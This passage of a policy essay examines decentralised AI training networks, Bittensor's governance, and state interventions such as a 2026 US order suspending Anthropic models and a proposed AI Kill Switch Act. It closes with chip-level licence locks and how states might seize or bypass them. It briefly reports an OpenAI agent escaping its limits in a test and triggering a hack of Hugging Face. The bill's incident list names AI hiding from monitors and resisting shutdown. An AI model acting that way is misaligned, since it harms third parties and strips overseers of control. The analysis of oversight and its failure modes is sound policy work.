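Lidin and colleagues gave this job to a validator. After each round of training, participants uploaded their proposed changes to the model. The validator applied a sample of these changes one at a time and measured whether the model got better at predicting text. It also checked whether each participant had trained on their assigned data. If a change helped more with random data than with the assigned data, the validator gave the participant a negative score, because they had probably copied someone else's work. The validator then chose which contributions everyone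 would download and average, after rescaling them so that no single one could dominate.

On average, 24.4 participants submitted changes in each round, and the validator accepted changes from 16.9 of them. At least 70 took part over the whole run.

Anyone could contribute to the training run, but Covenant AI directed it. Its team chose the model's design and data, and adjusted the learning rate (how far each step changes the weights) when participation fell and again when progress stalled. All the updates passed through storage accounts at one American company, Cloudflare. A court could order Cloudflare to close them, although the participants could probably move to another provider.

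### Prime Intellect and Psyche

Two other projects have restricted who can take part. The startup Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1 with approved participants only, up to 14 at a time. Nous Research also approves who may join its Psyche network, which has been training a 40-billion-parameter model called Consilience. Psyche's participants exchange updates after every training step, but they send only the largest changes and save the smaller ones until they add up to a significant change.

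A gatekeeper can keep out saboteurs and could refuse to start a dangerous run. But if one company decides who may join, it alone controls access to the network, even though the chips have many owners.

Prime Intellect has also used a network to improve an existing model. For INTELLECT-2, more than 800 machines generated practice answers for QwQ-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model, and a smaller group used the best answers to retrain it. Generating answers suits scattered machines because they can work from a slightly outdated copy of the model while they wait for the next one. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) reports that the machines generating answers used four times as much compute as those doing the training. Prime Intellect went back to a central cluster for the model's larger successor, INTELLECT-3.

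### What the networks have trained

MMLU, the benchmark in this table, is a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. Guessing gives a score of about 25%.

| Model | Who took part | Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Approved participants, up to 14 at once | 10 billion | 6 × 10^22 | 32.7% |
| Consilience (unfinished) | Approved participants | 40 billion | about 2.9 × 10^23 | 24.2% |
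| Covenant-72B | Anyone; at least 70 in all | 72 billion | about 4.8 × 10^23 | 67.1% |
| Teutonic-I | Anyone; 2,163 entries | 8.6 billion | Not published | 75.3% |
| Llama 2 70B, for comparison | Meta alone | 70 billion | about 8.4 × 10^23 | 65.6% |

*ImportAI 449* (2026) describes Covenant-72B as a model that would have pleased users in 2023 or 2024 but seems a bit old-fashioned in 2026.

Teutonic-I, the newest of the four network models, came from a contest on the same subnet. Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic-I 10B* describes how miners took the current best model, trained it further however they liked and submitted the result as a challenger. A challenger replaced the current best only if it predicted the same text measurably better. Between 2 June and 10 August 2026, 203 of the 2,163 challengers succeeded. The final model beats Covenant-72B on MMLU with about an eighth of the parameters.

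That is impressive for a small model, but each challenger came from a single miner, who could have trained it in an ordinary data centre. So the contest doesn't show that scattered chips can train a large model together. Dendrite Holdings also doesn't identify the training data or say whether anyone checked it for benchmark questions. *Teutonic Is Live*, an article on TAO Daily, a news site for Bittensor's community, had given targets of 30 billion parameters within a month and eventually a trillion.

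### The gap with frontier clusters

In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest training runs over the internet had used about 1,000 times less compute than frontier models such as xAI's Grok 4. Their compute had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier training. If both trends continued, internet runs would match frontier runs around the middle of 2031.

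More recent growth looks slower. Covenant-72B used eight times as much compute as INTELLECT-1, but Lidin and colleagues published its results about 15 months after Prime Intellect published INTELLECT-1's. That is roughly fivefold growth a year, no faster than at the frontier. Two runs are too few to establish a trend, but they give little sign that the gap is closing.

The network behind Covenant-72B could perform about 9 × 10^17 useful operations a second, roughly 1/300 of what a leading data centre could do. At that rate, the network would take three and a half years to reach the 10^26 FLOP limit in the metering example.

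To estimate how far such networks could grow, Epoch AI looked at earlier projects that pooled computers. Folding@home, in which volunteers simulated proteins, reached 2.4 × 10^18 operations a second at its peak. At that rate, 100 days would be enough for a training run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP, similar to GPT-4's. Bitcoin miners own about $30 billion of equipment, and the same money spent on AI chips could support a training run of 3 × 10^27 FLOP. Payment seems to attract far more hardware than volunteering does, which is a good argument for tokens.

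Adding participants also makes training less efficient, even with methods that need little communication. Going from one site to eight has the same effect as losing a third of the compute. If that pattern continued, 10,000 sites would need six times as much compute as a single cluster to train an equally good model. Epoch AI concludes that frontier-scale training over the internet is probably feasible, but that the networks are unlikely to gather enough chips this decade.

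### Who holds the stake

Lui and Sun examined almost two years of records from all 64 subnets active at the time, covering 121,567 wallets. In the median subnet, the richest 1% of wallets held 90% of the stake. In more than half the subnets, fewer than 1% of wallets together held a majority of the stake, which in a subnet with 2,000 wallets means fewer than 20.

These figures include miners, who don't need a large stake to do their work. Among validators alone, the top 1% still held 66% of the stake in the median subnet. Validators' stakes correlated strongly with their rewards, at 0.80 to 0.95 in most subnets. Miners' rewards had a correlation of only 0.10 to 0.30 with their trust scores, which measure the quality of their work.

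Lui and Sun work for FLock.io, another company in decentralised AI, and their data end in February 2025, just before Bittensor changed how it divides tokens among subnets. They found that larger and older subnets were less concentrated, so concentration may have fallen since. But one person can own several wallets, so the true concentration could be higher than they measured.

Tokens are for sale, so someone without a majority can buy one. In March 2026, the subnets' own tokens were worth about $1.4 billion together, or $11 million for the average subnet. Half of an average subnet's tokens would cost $5.5 million at the listed price. Buying that many would raise the price, perhaps several times over, but the purchase would still cost far less than a frontier cluster. The buyer would also need only to hold more tokens than the holders who take part. FalconX's *State of Bittensor*, whose author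 declares a financial interest in the network, puts the share of TAO staked to subnets at about 20%.

Lui and Sun propose capping the stake that counts for each wallet at the 88th percentile of wallet stakes. In their data, this would force an attacker to recruit a much larger coalition. The cap would work less well against one rich owner who split the tokens among hundreds of wallets. The network could counter this by checking people's identities, but that would bring back a gatekeeper.

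### Who can change the code

Token holders can't vote on changes to Bittensor's software. According to Bittensor's *Governance*, all such changes go through the Triumvirate, a group of three keyholders, any two of whom can act. The Opentensor Foundation, the organisation behind the network, appointed all three, so they are probably less independent than the 2-of-3 rule implies.

A December 2024 version of Bittensor's *Governance* describes a further check, in which a majority of a Senate of leading validators had to approve the Triumvirate's proposals. Developers have since removed the Senate from the software. According to the current page, "There is no on-chain voting today," so Bittensor has no turnout to measure.

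Bittensor's *Governance Plan* sets out a replacement, which was still in development in mid-2026. An appointed group of up to 20 people would make proposals, and two of the three members of the Triumvirate would have to approve each one. A group of up to 32 reviewers could then cancel an approved proposal. Half the review seats would go to the largest stakeholders and half to the owners of the highest-priced subnets.

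The default favours the Triumvirate, because a proposal takes effect unless at least 51% of the reviewers (17 of 32) vote against it within a day or two. If only 16 voted and all of them objected, the change would still go ahead. Low turnout, a common problem in voting systems, would therefore increase the power of the Triumvirate, which already holds the keys.

### The theft of July 2024

Bittensor's developers have used their emergency powers at least once, in response to a theft in 2024. In May, someone uploaded a fake version of a Bittensor software package that stole users' private keys. On 2 July, the thief used those keys to take about $8 million in tokens.

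The foundation noticed unusual transfers after 20 minutes. Fifteen minutes later, it put the network's validators behind a firewall, which stopped all transactions. The Block's *Bittensor identifies vulnerability behind $8 million exploit in post-mortem* (2024) reports that transactions had been frozen for about 35 hours when the foundation explained what had happened.

The episode shows that, in 2024 at least, one organisation could stop a network that was supposed to have no central operator. Most victims would be glad that someone could act so quickly, but a government could presumably have pressed the foundation to do the same.

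### Covenant AI's departure

On 9 April 2026, about a month after publishing its results, Covenant AI left Bittensor. Its founder, Sam Dare, called the network's governance "decentralization theatre" and said that co-founder Jacob Steeves controlled the Triumvirate and made changes whenever he liked. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) reports that Dare accused Steeves of suspending token payments to Covenant AI's subnets, taking away the company's power to moderate its own discussion channels, shutting down its infrastructure and selling tokens to pressure it. TAO fell 15% within two hours.

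Steeves denied this the next day. In The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026), he said he had no power to suspend payments and had only sold some of his tokens in Covenant AI's subnets, as any holder could. He said the sales were worth less than 1% of what he had invested in Dare's teams. He admitted temporarily stopping Dare from deleting posts that he described as honest criticism. He did not respond to the claim that he controlled the Triumvirate.

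The two accounts of the payments are partly compatible. Selling a subnet's tokens reduces its share of newly issued tokens, so a large holder can cut a team's income without any special privilege. It is unclear whether Steeves's sales were big enough to matter, but the rules would allow a richer holder to do the same on a larger scale.

The dispute also showed that nobody could replace a subnet's owner, so a team that left could go on collecting its 18%. TAO Daily's *Bittensor Community Presses Const on the Conviction Upgrade* describes Steeves's solution, which would award ownership according to "conviction", the number of tokens someone locks up multiplied by the time they stay locked. Locking 1,000 tokens for a year would count as much as locking 2,000 for six months. The score would peak halfway through the lock period, so a patient buyer could still take over a subnet, but not overnight,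 and the other holders would have some warning. Covenant AI's three subnets were to be the first to use the system.

TAO Daily's *Const Unveils Bittensor’s Most Aggressive Governance Roadmap Yet* reports that Steeves also presented a plan for the foundation to hand over its powers and dissolve. Meanwhile, he is listed as the first author of Teutonic-I, the model from Covenant AI's old subnet. This suggests that the network still depended heavily on its co-founder, though it doesn't prove Dare's accusations.

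### Who could refuse a dangerous run

Open networks prevent a monopoly over the models they produce. Covenant AI released its weights under a licence that lets anyone use them, so no company or government can take the model back. If a company kept its best model for itself, everyone else would still have the open ones, but those would be much weaker, and the company could use them too. The networks also don't limit anyone who already has a frontier cluster.

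Token-governed networks also make it harder to stop others from training AI. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) points out that training outside large data centres weakens regulators' usual point of control. Rules enforced only in those data centres can't stop an open network from training a model small enough for it to handle. Covenant AI's validator scored updates by whether they improved the model's predictions, so it would have accepted updates to a weapons-design model as readily as updates to a translation model.

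At present, the Triumvirate could probably refuse a run on everyone's behalf by changing the software to cut off a subnet. Critics object to this power, but if the foundation gives it up, fewer people will be able to abuse the network or to stop a dangerous run. A committee of independent keyholders could take over the power, but it could only withhold tokens. In a run like Covenant-72B, every participant has chips and a full copy of the model, so those who wanted to continue could organise elsewhere.

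The keyholders would need locks in the chips themselves to have a real veto, and open networks would complicate those too. FlexHEG's proposed exemption for small clusters with slow connections would probably cover most of Covenant-72B's participants, who could train over such connections because their method compressed each update more than 146-fold. A network of 4,000 eight-chip clusters would have 32,000 chips, as many as the large company in the metering example. By Epoch AI's extrapolation, the network would need about five times as much compute as the company for the same result, so a run that took the company 90 days would take the network around 15 months.

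Nobody has tried anything close to that size. The guarantee processors could count the clusters together by attaching their logs to the updates, but only if any cluster that exchanged updates with others lost its exemption. Thousands of small owners would then have to follow rules the exemption was meant to spare them.

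## Multichain, Nexperia and Anthropic: what happens when a state intervenes

The Opentensor Foundation chose to freeze Bittensor, but governments have forced stoppages on other companies. In 2023 Chinese police detained the head of Multichain, a cryptocurrency service, and the service then closed. In 2025 the Dutch government took powers over Nexperia, a chipmaker with a Chinese owner, and the company has since split in practice. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models.

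### Multichain: many nodes, one account

Multichain moved cryptocurrency between blockchains. Several computers, called nodes, jointly signed transfers through secure multi-party computation, so in principle no single node could move customers' money.

On 21 May 2023 police took Multichain's chief executive, Zhaojun, from his home. His colleagues contacted the node operators and learned that their access no longer worked. Crowdfund Insider's *Multichain Halts Operations as CEO Zhaojun’s Sister Now Detained by Chinese Authorities* (2023) quotes the team's explanation that the nodes "were actually running under Zhaojun’s personal cloud server account". Nobody else on the team could log in, and the police had confiscated his devices. In July unauthorised withdrawals took more than $130 million from the service, according to Blockworks' *Multichain*, and the company shut down.

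One person's account controlled every machine that signed, so Multichain in effect had one keyholder. His arrest was enough to stop the service, and anyone who got into the account might have been able to move the money. Nothing in the team's explanation suggests that the cryptography failed. If five organisations in different countries had each run a node under a 3-of-5 rule, four could have kept the service going after an arrest at the fifth.

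Customers couldn't have spotted the problem from the joint signatures, so auditors of an AI scheme would have to find out who can log in to each signing computer, who can reset it and who pays for it.

Multichain also kept the arrest quiet for weeks. The Block (2023) reports that the team first blamed "force majeure", then said only that it had lost contact with Zhaojun, and finally cited local laws as the reason for its silence. AI keyholders could each sign a short public statement every week. If one stopped, the others would know something was wrong, even if the law prevented anyone from explaining it.

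### Nexperia: one company under two governments

Nexperia makes simple chips that carmakers use in huge numbers. Its headquarters and some of its factories are in Europe, but it finished most of its chips in China. In autumn 2025 the Dutch government took the power to block or reverse major decisions at the company, because it feared that the Chinese owner, Wingtech, would move technology and production out of Europe. China responded by restricting exports from Nexperia's Chinese operations. The European side then stopped sending silicon wafers to the Chinese operations.

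The Dutch government later suspended its order, but an Amsterdam court had also suspended Wingtech's founder as Nexperia's chief executive. The two sides have since fought in their own countries' courts. A court in Dongguan froze about 2.14 billion yuan (roughly $330 million) of assets and Nexperia's stakes in four Chinese subsidiaries, according to the state-run newspaper Global Times' *Chinese court freezes Nexperia-linked assets* (2026). In November 2026 Nexperia began a $2 billion claim in Amsterdam, alleging that Wingtech, its founder and two of Nexperia's own Chinese companies built a separate supply chain in China. Wingtech denies this, according to Global Times' *Wingtech rejects allegations in Nexperia's $2 billion lawsuit* (2026).

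On 11 November the Amsterdam court ordered Wingtech to withdraw some of its claims in China or face penalties of up to €300 million. Wingtech plans to appeal and says the ruling has no legal effect in China (Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026)). The officials the court put in charge will now look for buyers for a majority or minority stake (Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026)). They deny planning to divide the company, but Wingtech says they have proposed separating the Chinese operations.

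Wingtech lost control of Nexperia's European half despite owning the company, and the Dutch government could not control the Chinese half. Each side could disrupt the other by withholding wafers or finished chips, but neither could make the other's factories work for it. Countries sharing an AI cluster under crossed custody would be in much the same position.

This kind of mutual dependence can end, because a side that loses half its supply chain has a strong reason to build a replacement. Nexperia alleges that this has already happened in China. AI chips are far harder to make than Nexperia's products, so replacing them would take longer. An AI cluster without crossed custody would split more easily than Nexperia did, because each site could run models on its own from the first day.

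### Anthropic: two models withdrawn within hours

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department ordering it to cut off access to its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't reliably sort its customers by nationality, so within hours it withdrew both models from everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says Fable 5 was deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

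The government believed someone had found a way round Fable's safeguards against hacking. Rozenshtein (2026) sets out two accounts in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the technique could make a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the weakness or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the technique had found only a few minor, already known flaws that other companies' public models could also find.

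The department probably used an "is informed" letter, which lets it require an export licence immediately, without the public consultation that a new rule needs. It had already used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. Just Security calls the breadth of this order unprecedented, because earlier letters concerned exports to particular parties.

By 27 June the department had relaxed the order to let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5 (Fortune, 2026). It then withdrew the controls entirely, and Anthropic restored global access to Fable on 1 July (Bove, 2026). In return, Anthropic had agreed to strengthen its cybersecurity safeguards and cooperate more closely with the government, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce Lifts Export Restrictions on Anthropic AI Models* (2026).

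Shared keys would not have kept the models running. The department only needed Anthropic to stop, and an American company with American staff could do that without the other keyholders' approval. A partner abroad with its own chips and a copy of the weights might have kept running the models. But Rozenshtein considers weights the clearest case for export controls, so the government could have tried to stop Anthropic from sending them abroad.

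If foreign keyholders had to inspect a model before approving its use, an order like this would also prevent the inspection, because it bans access by foreign nationals. They could still refuse to sign, but if they signed, they would be approving a workload they hadn't seen.

The partial reopening is the most worrying part for distributed control. For a few days, organisations on a government list could use Mythos 5 while the public could not. Nothing suggests that anyone exploited this for political gain, but a president who wanted exclusive access to a powerful model could likewise withdraw it from everyone and then readmit a chosen few.

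### Licensing without a licensing law

Ten days before the letter, the White House had issued an executive order on advanced AI. The order set up a voluntary framework for companies to let the government examine new models for up to 30 days before release, and it explicitly ruled out a mandatory licence.

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argued in August that the government has created a licensing system anyway (*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, 2026). On 26 June, two weeks after the letter to Anthropic, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. OpenAI agreed to this voluntarily, but it had just seen what could happen to a company that refused. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a broad launch.

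The government reportedly finished its framework in early August but had still not published it on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders did not know: which models it covered, who could see it, and whether it prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question would matter a great deal to a scheme with foreign keyholders.

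In the terms used for AI chips, this is close to an operating licence with one keyholder. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* explains that the executive order gives the work to the Treasury with the defence and homeland security departments. But they all answer to the president. In Conner's hypothetical example, a government secretly names the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leaves out its Democratic counterpart. Under an unpublished framework, the excluded party might never find out.

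Conner accepts that a government may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, and that another administration might have acted similarly against Anthropic. He wants Congress to make such restrictions temporary, public and subject to court review, and possibly to give itself the power to overrule them. Anthropic also says the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a fair, transparent process set out in law.

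### The AI Kill Switch Act

In July 2026, US Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, proposed a bill that would put one such power into law. Days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that one of its agents escaped its limits in a security test and set off a hack of the AI company Hugging Face (Rozen (2026), in *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers*). Lieu was still pushing to pass the bill in August.

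The U.S. House of Representatives' draft *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) covers companies that earn at least $500 million a year from an AI system whose development used more than $100 million of computing. They would have to be able to stop the system, cut off users and suspend suspicious accounts. The Department of Homeland Security would also consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing the model or giving it fewer chips.

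After a serious incident, the department could order a company to take any proportionate action, including a complete shutdown. Qualifying incidents include:

- unintended behaviour by an AI system that kills at least ten people or does $100 million of damage;
- an AI system hiding its abilities or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- an AI system pursuing a goal that neither its developer nor its operator intended;
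- interference with a lawful instruction to shut an AI system down.

The company would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. If the department didn't reply within five days, the request would be denied. The company could also go to a federal appeals court. Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day. At that maximum, a company with $500 million in annual revenue would lose a year's revenue in 25 days.

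The bill addresses AI that escapes human control, so it would do little against a person who misuses AI that works as intended, such as a chief executive who tells a million agents to help with a coup. It also wouldn't cover a government cluster that sold nothing to outside customers. The bill gives the stopping power to one department and sets no expiry date for its orders. If an order lapsed after two weeks unless a court or Congress extended it, the department could still act quickly but couldn't keep a company's models offline indefinitely on its own authority.

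### Why stopping is easier than starting

Under a 4-of-7 rule, it takes four keyholders to approve a workload and four to block one. But the government that hosts the chips has physical possession of them, so under any signature rule it can stop them without a keyholder's help, by cutting the power or sending in the police.

Starting the cluster is harder than stopping it if the chips enforce licences. The host government then needs four signatures, a readable copy of the model and people who can operate the cluster. It can force the staff in the building to help, but it can't force a keyholder in another country to sign. Today's chips don't check for such signatures, so a government that has the site and the weights can both stop the cluster and start it.

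A state that can shut down AI clusters can also use that power to run AI alone if it exempts its own. Suppose a government shuts down every large cluster in the country except one that it controls. It then has the country's only working AI fleet, without having obtained a single foreign signature. To prevent this, the government's cluster needs locks too, and its foreign keyholders should check whether rival clusters are still running before they renew its licence.

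### Orders and licences

Governments usually start with the law, which takes fewer resources than force. They can order a company to stop, or require it to apply for permission and then refuse. Sometimes they can also order it to start. The US Defense Production Act, for example, lets the president require companies to prioritize certain government contracts.

Keyholders in several jurisdictions are a good defence against an order to start, because a company can't hand over signatures it doesn't control. The defence is stronger if the signature rule is in the silicon, because a government could make removing a firmware rule a condition of the company's next permit.

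The same keyholders can't prevent an order to stop. At most, they can keep sites running elsewhere, if those sites already have what they need. Legal objections may also come too late. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog questions whether merely being able to use a hosted model counts as an export under the Commerce Department's rules. Anthropic also disagreed with the order but complied the same day.

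### Arresting the keyholders

A state can arrest keyholders to get the signatures it lacks. Under a 4-of-7 rule with a cap of three keyholders per country, a government that coerces all of its own keyholders is still one short of the four it needs to approve or block a workload.

The four keyholders abroad could then reshare the key among themselves and new members, which would make the three captured shares useless. But resharing would need all four, so it would fail if one was ill or out of reach. With nine keyholders and the same threshold of four, six would remain abroad. The cap of three per country would still leave any single government one share short of the threshold.

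A captured keyholder could also use a duress code, a second PIN that makes a signing device appear to work while it sends an alarm and produces a useless signature. This may gain an hour or two, but captors can discover the trick by trying the signature on a chip, and may then hurt the keyholder.

The system would be safer if keyholders were unable to comply with government pressure. Each institution could split its key among several officials, keep their devices in a guarded office and delay unusual requests by a day. An official stopped by police at an airport could truthfully say they had nothing to hand over. Governments can still threaten a keyholder's relatives, even when the keyholder lives abroad, but if the key is split they would have to find and threaten several families at once, which is harder to do in secret.

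### Seizing the site

If soldiers take the data centre, they can use its chips until the licences expire. Suppose every licence lasts a week and all the chips renew on Monday. Plotters will move in on Monday evening, because that gives them nearly seven days' use of the whole cluster, compared with one day if they wait until Sunday.

Staggered renewals would remove that advantage. If a seventh of the chips renew each day, a plotter who strikes just after a renewal has one batch with seven days left, one with six, and so on down to one. That adds up to 28 batch-days, or four days' use of the whole cluster. A plotter who strikes just before a renewal gets three days' use. The plotter would also lose a seventh of the chips every day, which would disrupt a large training run from the start.

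Staff might be able to end the licences immediately by cutting the power. In Petrie's design, a chip's usage allowance is zero whenever it powers on, so a shutdown cancels whatever remains. If staff cut the power before the soldiers could stop them, the soldiers could be left with chips that needed new signatures. An accidental power failure would also cancel the licences, so the keyholders would have to be able to renew them quickly after one.

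FlexHEG's enclosure would erase its secrets if someone opened it, but a government could leave the enclosures shut and use the cluster until the licences lapse. A panic button would let staff erase the keys as soon as a seizure began. If that permanently disabled 32,000 chips, a false alarm would cost about $1 billion, at $30,000 a chip. Staff would hesitate to press the button, and a disgruntled employee could do the same damage deliberately.

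For the model, erasing the readable copy of the weights and the current session key would be enough. The encrypted file would survive, and the keyholders could unlock it again after the crisis. Keeping that file also matters legally, because the AI Kill Switch Act would require a company to preserve its model's weights after a shutdown order. None of these measures helps if the soldiers have already copied the readable weights and have access to unlocked chips elsewhere.

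### Pressing the chipmaker

A government with power over the chipmaker can try to have the lock removed. It could demand new firmware, as in the case of Nvidia and a cooperative operator, or secretly have a weakness designed into the next generation of chips. Co-signed firmware and keys wired into the chip protect against forced firmware changes, but a designed-in weakness is harder to detect. Aarne and Petrie mention long-standing speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards, and they think a weakness in physical defences could be even harder to spot.

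One proposal is for rival blocs to each supply part of the lock. Every signal would pass through two security processors built to the same specification, one from each bloc, and the unit would shut down if their outputs differed. A backdoor in one processor would achieve nothing unless the other had a matching one. Both blocs would still have to trust the enclosure around the part that compares the outputs, so they could put one bloc's enclosure inside the other's. Countries outside the blocs could rely on the result as long as the two blocs didn't collude.

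Each bloc could also build the enclosures for the other's chips, since neither wants its rival to escape the controls. Aarne and Petrie wouldn't have each bloc build the other's licence-checking processor, because a hidden flaw in it could let one bloc shut down the other's chips.

Doubling the parts would add cost, and a government could still replace the shared system instead of attacking it, by ordering the factories on its territory to make a separate line of chips without any lock.

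### Waiting for unlocked chips

No arrangement of keyholders can stop a state from running chips that don't need their signatures. The state might stockpile such chips before the rules take effect, smuggle them, or make its own. Aarne and Petrie propose an international register of chip factories, AI chips and data centres, with intelligence agencies looking for anything missing from it. If the other parties learned this way that a country was building a supply of unlocked chips, they could withhold manufacturing equipment or prepare their own response, but the register itself wouldn't stop production.

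Few countries can make advanced AI chips, and most of the others that could try would need years and foreign equipment. The locks therefore mainly delay anyone trying to escape them, and how much the delay matters depends on who that is. A president with two years left in office can't wait five years for a new factory, and a chief executive could lose the job long before the first chip arrived. A stable one-party state can plan over ten years, so for it the scheme works more like an arms-control treaty, which it can leave after long and fairly visible preparation.

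The locks may also encourage governments to develop their own chips. Iran learned from Eurodif not to depend on foreign supply, and a government that has been refused a licence will want its own chips. Licences for ordinary uses should be easy to get, because every refusal strengthens the case for a domestic chip industry.

### Governments with good reasons

The same defences would restrain an elected government acting lawfully. Suppose hackers backed by a hostile state attack a country's electricity grid, and the country's government needs most of the national cluster to find and repair the damage. It would have to ask foreign keyholders for approval, and some of them might be slow, nervous or friendly with the attacker. Voters could reasonably object that keyholders they can't remove have a say in their country's defence.

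Part of this objection disappears if the power to stop AI workloads is separate from the power to start them. Conner, Anthropic and the sponsors of the AI Kill Switch Act all want governments to be able to halt dangerous AI. Requiring foreign signatures wouldn't interfere with that, because it would restrict only a government that wanted to run a very large workload over its partners' objections.

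For emergencies of that kind, each host could have a reserve of chips that domestic institutions can license on their own. In the earlier example of a site with 8,000 chips, a 10% reserve would be 800 chips, enough to run 25 copies of a model that needs 32 chips, compared with 250 copies for the whole site. To prevent a leader from taking sole control of the reserve, its licence could require signatures from a court and the opposition as well as the government. But nobody knows how many copies of a future model would be enough for a coup, so any choice of reserve size is a guess.

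Armed forces are the hardest case. A major power is unlikely to let foreigners hold keys to computers it would use in a war, and its partners may not insist, since they would want the same exemption. Only civilian clusters would then have locks, and a head of state planning to seize power would already command the military ones.
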